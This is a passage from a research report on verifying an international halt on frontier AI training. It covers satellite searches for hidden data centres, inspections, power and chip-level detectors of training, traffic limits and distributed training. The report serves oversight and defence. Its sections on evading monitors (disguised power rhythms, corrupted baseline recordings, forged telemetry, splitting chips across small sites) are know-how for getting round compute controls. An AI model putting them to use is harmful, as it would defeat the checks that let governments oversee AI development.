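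Next they look for air-quality permits. American data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often gives the address, the owner, and the number and size of the generators.

The researchers then identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and count or measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit. Two formulas do the rest:

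IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

IT power is the power that goes to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The server and IT overhead, which Epoch AI often sets at 1.74, covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that AI chips need.

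A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI assumes that a Google facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power. The cooling capacity should be between the IT power and the peak power, so the IT power is between 175 and 210 MW. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or about 1,220 with overhead. If the building held only H100s (Google mostly uses its own chips), it would have between 144,000 and 173,000 of them, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about three months.

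Cooling equipment can run at different settings, so a data center's true power capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model's figures were between 77 and 118 percent of the other estimates available for comparison. The researchers had tuned the model using the same data, so this comparison probably overstates its accuracy, but they expect four out of five power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

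The number of chips is less certain than the power, because it depends on which chips are inside. Horinger draws 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, well above the figure for an actual H100, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, but inspectors couldn't do this if they didn't know who owned the site. They could tolerate the uncertainty at first, because they would only need to decide whether a building was worth a visit.

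Epoch AI's catalog covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, by September 2026. The latest estimate, from December 3, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79. Working mostly from public sources, the group tripled its coverage in a year when the world's stock of chips roughly doubled. But the owners of these sites mostly announced them or applied for permits, and few had any reason to hide them. The group also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing capacity.

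### Searching without a tip

Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a tip. The Federation of American Scientists report says satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize. The report deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and have none of the usual features.

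Satellite images of an entire country would be affordable. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering all 9.6 million square kilometers of China would cost at least $144 million, and large governments have their own satellites. Examining the images would be harder, and would require software that could pick out buildings likely to be data centers.

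Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program of this kind in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, but acknowledge that this threshold is based only on this analysis.

The sample is too small to prove much. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW, so the program might start to work anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample. If there were 20, finding all of them would still be consistent with a program that misses about one large site in seven. Nobody had tried to disguise the sites for the test.

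A program that checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would give inspectors 10,000 false leads. Most of the data centers it correctly flagged would have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate from 2024 that more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to work other than AI.

### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

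Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of site. The table adds the time each would need for a 10^27 FLOP training run at 8-bit precision and 40 percent of rated speed.

| Site, H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else such cooling is found | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Very large industrial sites | 5 months |
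| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly much larger buildings | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings | 400 years |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has cooling that looks out of place on a building its size. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so they are normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings.

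A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building that would attract no attention on a mid-sized office. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Planes and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside, and a government can keep the aircraft out of its airspace.

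Electricity use also becomes a weaker clue as sites get smaller. A data center draws a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines totaling 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW, and an AI site could easily be disguised as one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size what it was for. A 1 MW site would be hard to tell apart from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, unless finer measurements on the grid could distinguish them.

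Overhead searches could enforce a high compute cap much better than a low one. A one-year training run at a single site would need 40 MW of H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP and 160 MW to reach 4 × 10^27. Satellites would have a good chance of finding either site if nobody disguised it. But no overhead search could enforce the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a container with 100 H100s could reach it in five months.

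Because 10 MW is a limit on power, the amount of computing that fits within it also depends on the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress beyond the H100 would fit 40,000 H100-equivalents into 10 MW. Huawei's chips would need 84 MW for the same capacity, based on Horinger's ratio. A project that had diverted the newest Nvidia chips would therefore be much harder to find than one that relied on Chinese production. Stopping chip production would at least keep this problem from getting worse.

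### What a determined state could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its data centers, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, and warn that nobody has studied concealment well. A project with the 40,000 H100-equivalents needed for a one-year training run would be in the middle of the range.

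Power is probably the easier half of the problem for a government hiding a data center, because it can generate its own electricity away from the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a single reactor could power the whole site.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that it is difficult to hide the enormous chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. But some data centers have no visible chillers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. A site beside a river could use its water instead of cooling towers, since two cubic meters a second, warmed by 5°C,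 would carry away about 40 MW of heat.

Syria hid a nuclear reactor in much this way. In April 2008, US intelligence officials said that construction at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, had begun around 2001. In 2005 they received indications that Syria and North Korea were working on something in the region, and they searched satellite images and found a large building they couldn't identify. It had none of the outward signs of a reactor, such as a cooling system or a heavy power supply. Syria had added walls and a false roof to change the building's shape, and had buried the pipes that carried river water. The officials identified the reactor only in 2007, after they obtained photographs taken inside, and Israel bombed it that September.

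The Al Kibar reactor resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon, which produces about 25 MW of heat, roughly as much as 25,000 H100s. It took about six years to identify. Satellites had already photographed the building, but the decisive evidence came from inside it. Six years would be far too long in a halt, because a site with 40,000 H100-equivalents could complete six training runs of 10^27 FLOP in that time. Histories of hidden facilities also include only those that, like Al Kibar, were eventually found.

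Better sensors could shorten the search. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists report suggests that heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations might be visible at that resolution. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near the building, so they are useful only for confirming that a suspected site is a data center.

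### Employees, suppliers and spies

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each of these three could in principle reveal a hidden site without the others, and all rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. These figures probably exclude the people who built and maintained the data centers.

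The risk of exposure depends heavily on how many people are involved in the project. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance each year of revealing it. With 300 people, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − 0.999^1,500, or 78 percent. With 30 people, it is 14 percent. The rate is invented, and a government would choose and watch its staff carefully, so the true chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to replace some of the engineers, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the project.

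*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends that governments encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymous reporting channels, cash rewards, and asylum for them and their families. The rewards, like those in CNAS's proposal on chip smuggling, are modeled on the American securities whistleblower program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. A secret government project would be unlikely to pay any penalty, so the parties to a halt would have to fund the rewards themselves.

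Intelligence agencies could also watch where AI researchers work. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are worth watching, few enough for agencies to notice if several specialists left for jobs that nobody could describe. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, six include satellites, five include whistleblower protection, and only two, both from MIRI, include monitoring where researchers work.

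Inspectors could also look for leads by asking suppliers where each large order of transformers, generators, switches or cooling equipment went, since a data center needs these as well as chips. Avoiding one kind of detection can expose a project to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites and has to hire one of the few companies that know how. More contractors can build underground, but the work would still involve more people than an ordinary site.

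Intercepting a data center's communications would probably help less, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the network inside the building, which operators can cut off from the internet. Agencies would learn more from the messages and payments of the people involved. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side use its own satellites and other technical means to verify the other's compliance, and barred both from interfering with those means. The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's cooperation, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

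### Getting inside a suspect building

Even with a good lead, someone eventually has to look inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state may not refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. A government that demands an inspection may reveal how it learned about the site, and it would be embarrassed if the building turned out to be a refrigerated warehouse. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Warrants could make inspections more routine, though the judge would probably want to see evidence that an intelligence agency would rather keep secret.

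Evidence of a large data center is harder to remove before an inspection than evidence of chemical weapons. A covert project with 40,000 H100s would have to move 5,000 servers, and the building's power supply and cooling would still be there, so inspectors would have plenty to find even if the host had a few days' notice. If the host refused entry, the other side could treat the refusal itself as an open violation of the agreement.

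Inspections could also cover declared data centers, since a government could hide undeclared chips in a closed-off room of one, where the power use and cooling would surprise nobody. Baker and colleagues suggest doing what nuclear inspectors do, which is to check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. For data centers built before the halt, inspectors would have to measure the building themselves and compare its total power use with that of the chips they had counted.

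### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart think governments should put most of their effort into tracking chips, for three reasons. First, a state could probably hide the sites that matter. A project with 100,000 H100s could spread them over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Each site would look like many ordinary data centers. Second, an agreement covers AI chips, and most data centers have none. Requiring governments to declare every medium-sized data center would bring in sites that run classified networks, which no military wants foreigners to visit. Third, few companies make the chips, so following each one from the factory is comparatively easy.

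The last argument is strong for new chips but weak for those already sold. Even a careful count might leave 650,000 H100-equivalents untraced. Tracking can't locate those chips, so someone has to find the buildings that house them. The count also depends partly on how visible the buildings are, as in AI Futures Project's estimate.

Chip tracking doesn't resolve the concern about classified sites either. If a military data center draws 50 MW and its government declares no AI chips there, the other side will want proof. An inspector could perhaps confirm that the racks contained ordinary processors without seeing what they were running, but would still have to enter the site.

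In practice the disagreement is about emphasis, since Scher and Thiergart also want governments to monitor data-center construction. The best balance depends on how a covert project distributes its chips. A search for buildings has a fair chance of finding 40,000 H100s in one place, and hiding them better would take more time and more accomplices. If the project split them among eight sites of 5,000, each site would fall between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range where Clymer's test gives no result, and inspectors would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

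## Checking that declared data centers are not training

During a halt, most of the world's AI chips would sit in declared data centers, where inspectors would know how many chips there were but not what they were computing. Governments could have a site's chips switched off and check that they stay off, or let them keep serving existing models and check that they do nothing else.

### Switching chips off

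Shutdown is the more reliable option and by far the more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the fallback for any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, because one person can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. Inspectors can also check it easily with a power meter, provided that the chips are off and not just idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review of how AI sites affect power networks, puts the draw of an idle site at 20 to 25 percent of full power. Inspectors should therefore insist that owners disconnect the servers, because a small load is much easier to notice when the servers should be drawing nothing than when it adds to a large idle load.

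A complete shutdown would end every service that runs on AI chips and idle about $760 billion worth of them, at $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price in the largest American smuggling case. But governments might not need to go that far. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the grid, attributes less than half of the energy used for AI computing to inference. If inference also uses less than half of the chips, governments could switch off more than half of the world's stock and still leave enough to run today's services. Owners would presumably object, because they could use the spare chips to sell more inference.

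A government that expels the inspectors can switch its chips back on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They left this out of their draft so that people could keep the benefits of existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments would be more willing to join an agreement that let permitted work continue.

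### What training looks like from outside

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then all exchange these results at the same time and start the next step. They do little arithmetic during the exchange, so the whole site's power draw dips by about 30 percent, roughly once a second.

Serving a model has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and each copy of the model handles its own. Over a day, training looks like a steady industrial load, while the load from serving rises when people start work and falls at night. This daily pattern is weak evidence, though, because an operator could fill the quiet hours with permitted work such as bulk document processing.

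The difference in network traffic between training and serving a model is larger. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. A server helping to train it would have to exchange about 1.3 terabytes at every step, or more than 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips serving the same model receives and sends only text, so it needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less.

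### Finding the rhythm in a site's power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could pick out the once-a-second dips. The difficulty is that the rhythm wanders. One overheating chip slows down all the others, so a test that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Their program instead cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for the path through the pieces with the highest score:

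score = average over the pieces of (strength of the line above its surroundings − penalty for changing frequency)

A real training run scores well because its frequency drifts slowly. Inference produces plenty of fluctuation, but no single line that lasts.

The team had no measurements from a real data center, so it simulated all of its data. It based the training part of the simulation on published power-use figures, but the inference part is its own model, which nobody has checked against real traces. The team compared 200 simulated sites running a large training job with 200 running inference instead, and all 400 sites also ran a few small training jobs in the background. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, the program caught at least 96 percent of the large training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98 percent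 with no drift but only 59 percent with slight drift.

The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, so ordinary billing data would be useless. Equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In the simulation, a circuit that almost completely blocked the relevant frequencies cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. Batteries large enough to smooth the load would erase the signal, and a site might have them innocently, because grid operators dislike swings in power demand. Inspectors would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries.

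Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training. The detector caught at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but in tests on a small model it took 81 to 93 percent more computation to get the same result. When the team watched each disguised run for a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, it caught 87 percent of them. Almost all the others would have escaped this test however long the team watched. Whether a run escaped depended on its rhythm, which an operator can partly control, so the detection rate against an expert would probably be lower than 87 percent.

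Training may also be harder to detect at a large site, where a run can make up a small share of the load. The smallest share tested was a fifth, and the detector found the training every time. A run on 40,000 chips at a site with 400,000 would be only a tenth of the load, which is below the tested range, so inspectors should meter each hall separately.

An alarm from such a meter would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove a violation. The program detects a rhythm, and bulk inference and the chips' built-in power controls can produce a similar one. If the halt permits small training runs, those would produce real training signals as well.

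### Measuring individual chips

Probes attached to single chips give much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy. They then tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they used a classifier that had learned from the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

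In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did about as well using the readings that chips report about themselves. But those readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could forge them.

A monitor can instead record the permitted work and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026) did this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 and a very small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

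The method depends on the original recordings. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the site performs it, so they would soon notice the omission. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording closely. They could also test the monitor occasionally with known training, though that wouldn't expose every corrupted recording.

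Monitoring every chip this way would be hard. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 40,000 probes would raise about 109,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of probes together. Probing a random sample of chips would be cheaper, but sampling would work less well here than it does for counting chips, because the operator would know which chips had probes.

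### Limiting traffic between servers

Governments could also make training impractical by restricting how fast servers exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in a project supervised by MIRI's technical governance team, using two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation, the heaviest permitted task, peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second.

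Researchers have proposed limiting network traffic to 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, a single exchange of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. Loading the finished model onto a server would take just as long, so inspectors would need to make an exception for approved models. The researchers also tested a low-communication training method, in which servers exchange updates only occasionally. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold but still produced easily visible bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

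A software version would take an engineering team a few weeks to install and would reveal little about the operator's business. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fake because it runs on the operator's own machines, so a halt between rivals would need separate devices on the cables. The test was also tiny compared with a real data center, where one copy of a model may occupy dozens of chips or more.

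Traffic limits also do not affect training inside a single group of connected chips. A modern server rack has the computing capacity of about 100 H100s, so it could reach the MIRI draft's post-training ceiling in about two weeks and its cap on new models in five months. Traffic limits can stop a site from running a frontier model's pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage of training, but inspectors would need other ways to enforce caps this low.

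### Why reinforcement learning is harder to restrain

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which involve running the model just as serving customers does, so a power meter or a traffic limiter may not distinguish the two.

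Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a weakness of traffic limits but did not test it. Clymer, the safety researcher who ran the satellite-image test, is more pessimistic. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, he says he thinks existing prototypes for checking inference would hardly slow training.

A halt that lets data centers keep running has a serious gap. Companies that serve frontier models already have the weights, so they can skip the pretraining that meters and traffic limits are good at detecting.

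Clymer suggests three stronger checks and thinks that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible:

- Inspectors rerun a sample of the site's outputs on other machines and confirm that the declared model produced them. They would have to account for all but 0.01 percent of the output data, while the prototypes he reviewed left about 1 percent unexplained.
- Inspectors work out how much computation or memory the declared requests needed, and confirm that this accounts for more than 95 percent of what the site has.
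- Inspectors have the servers' memory erased every few minutes and the approved model loaded again.

He estimates that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these checks, or less if AI greatly sped up their research. The estimate comes from about a week's work, and nobody has demonstrated any of the checks at the required strength.

Rerunning outputs looks the most promising. Small rounding differences used to make it hard to reproduce a model's answers exactly, so a dishonest operator could explain away mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that most inference on Nvidia chips is exactly reproducible if the operator records a few extra details, such as how many requests the chip handled together. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check enough samples for a site of any size. If one answer in 10,000 were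 false, inspectors would need to check about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

### What inspectors could use, and when

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras. They would mostly monitor the hardware, checking who enters, which machines those people touch, and whether anyone has added a cable. Seals on server cabinets help reveal tampering, but a capable government might defeat them, so guards and cameras would still have to watch the sealed equipment.

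The number of inspectors needed is manageable. Epoch AI's catalog lists 86 sites that together hold 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Keeping ten inspectors on duty at each site around the clock would take about 4,300 people, assuming five people to cover each post.

Unplugging the fast cables between racks would also be quick, and a camera could confirm that they stayed unplugged. This might disrupt very large models that run across several racks. It would slow pretraining a great deal but slow reinforcement learning much less.

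Network taps, which copy or record the data passing through a cable, would take longer. They work only if they intercept nearly everything, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the edge of a data center that stores only hashes, short codes calculated from the data, while the operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask for a record, they can check it against its hash to see whether anyone has altered it.

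Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design that combines taps with guards, cameras and a sealed room where machines rerun random samples. The goal is for the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Monitoring all the world's chips would then cost less than $76 billion, or ideally less than $7.6 billion, while a full shutdown would idle $760 billion of chips. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, but the design is a working draft, and engineers would have to build a complete version and test it by attacking it before installing it.

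| Measure | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | First day | Ends the site's services |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | First day, starting with the largest sites | Show the hardware but not the computation |
| Unplugging cables between racks | Probably weeks | Does little against reinforcement learning |
| Fast power meters | Probably months | Tested only on simulated sites |
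| Devices that limit traffic | About a year | Do not restrain training inside a rack |
| Taps and rerunning outputs | Probably about a year | No full-strength demonstration |
| Accounting for computation or memory | Probably about a year | No full-strength demonstration |
| Security features inside chips | Two years or more | Rivals must trust the chip, and owners may have to replace old ones |

The one-year figures come from Clymer, who suggests that on-chip features might be ready after two years of work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, expecting operators to be able to get around both on-chip and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready. Governments could start developing the technology before they agree on a halt. Otherwise, they will spend at least the first year choosing between shutting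 sites down and accepting weak evidence about what those sites are doing.

### If inspectors have only power data

Some governments might allow a meter outside the building but no inspectors or taps inside. A total energy reading alone would then reveal very little about how much computation had taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive an upper limit on what an operator could hide:

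hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy cost of a hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being processed, while an 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the energy total couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the site's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast. This worst case occurs when the site declares work worth 42 percent of its capacity. Hidden work could then fill all the remaining time, limited by the speed of the chips and not by the energy total. The researchers also constructed a specific schedule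 that hid 0.41 of capacity. If H100s behaved the same way, a site with 100,000 of them could secretly complete 10^27 FLOP in about nine months.

A fast power meter would make ordinary pretraining risky, but reinforcement learning could still go undetected, as could runs too small to stand out from the rest of the load. Disguised pretraining might also escape detection, though it would take the same site about nine months instead of five. No one could tell from power readings whether the site was serving an approved model or a forbidden one.

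Kimpson and colleagues reduce the hidden share to 0.059 with the strongest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work under known conditions. At that level, the site would need more than five years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but two days to reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

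## Working out whether training could move to many small sites

Searches for hidden data centers rely on the assumption that training needs many chips in one place. If a developer could spread a run over hundreds of ordinary buildings, satellites would have almost nothing to detect. The MIRI draft would still require registration, since it counts chips networked for one task as a single cluster. But inspectors who found a building with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would have to show that it was part of a larger network. Researchers have been developing distributed training for years, mostly for legitimate reasons. Large companies want to link data centers because few places can supply enough power for the biggest runs, and smaller groups want to pool chips that they own separately.

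### How sites can train together over slow links

In the simplest method, which chips inside a single data center already use, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites average their changes after every step. Each exchange is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needs about 235,000 steps. Over a household connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

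DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a 2023 method that lets each site take many steps before it exchanges anything. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. A coordinator averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back.

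With M sites, the coordinator calculates

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (weights before the round − weights after H steps).

It treats this average as one large training step and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, reports that this produces a much better model than plain averaging does.

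Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of after every step reduces traffic 500-fold, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model trained on two machines. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.1 with an exchange after every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512.

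Later methods also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, which sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average is 14 × 64 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than the usual 32. The sites save the changes they leave out and add them to later rounds. They exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than in the simplest method.

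Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of the work is running the model on separate tasks. Epoch AI describes the INTELLECT-2 run, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts at tasks to train a 32-billion-weight model. A developer who can pretrain a model across many sites could therefore probably spread out the later stages of training too.

### What limits a run over many sites

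The time for one exchange is roughly

exchange time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed.

Sending an update for a model with 160 billion weights over a link of 100 megabits a second would take 14 hours at 32 bits per weight, but about six minutes at 0.22 bits per weight. Sites lose little time if the computing between exchanges lasts much longer than the transfer.

Memory is a harder limit, because each site has to hold the whole model, along with the gradients and running averages that training needs. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, can train a model with about 91 billion weights. For a larger model, several sites can each hold some of the layers, but they then have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout each training step, which needs far more traffic.

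Adding sites also makes the computation less efficient. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites effectively divided it by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

The largest known training run over the internet is Covenant-72B, which its developers announced in March 2026. The table compares it with three others, using the standard estimate that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word).

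| Run | Weights | Computation, FLOP | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in five data centers |

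Orion-100B was a test, not a finished model. Its developers stopped training after about two days to save money (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). The test showed that a model of that size can be split between machines in different cities and still train at about 65 percent of the speed of an ordinary data center, but not how good the resulting model would be.

Covenant-72B used about half the computation that the MIRI draft's cap allows, a thousandth of what Grok 4 took and perhaps an eight-thousandth of what a frontier model takes today. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a single data center on nearly twice as much text. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thinks people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. Each of its sites had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s,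 and so would exceed the draft's registration threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, while frontier runs grew fivefold a year. If frontier runs stopped growing and internet runs kept growing at the same rate, an eight-thousandfold gap would close in three years. But internet runs grew because people openly pooled more chips, which a halt would prevent. No larger run seems to have finished since March. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much bigger run, but the outcome is unclear.

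Even without a halt, Epoch AI doesn't expect these networks to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they can't gather enough chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that authorities could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. A government that already has enough chips wouldn't face the main obstacle Epoch AI identifies.

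### Rahman's simulator

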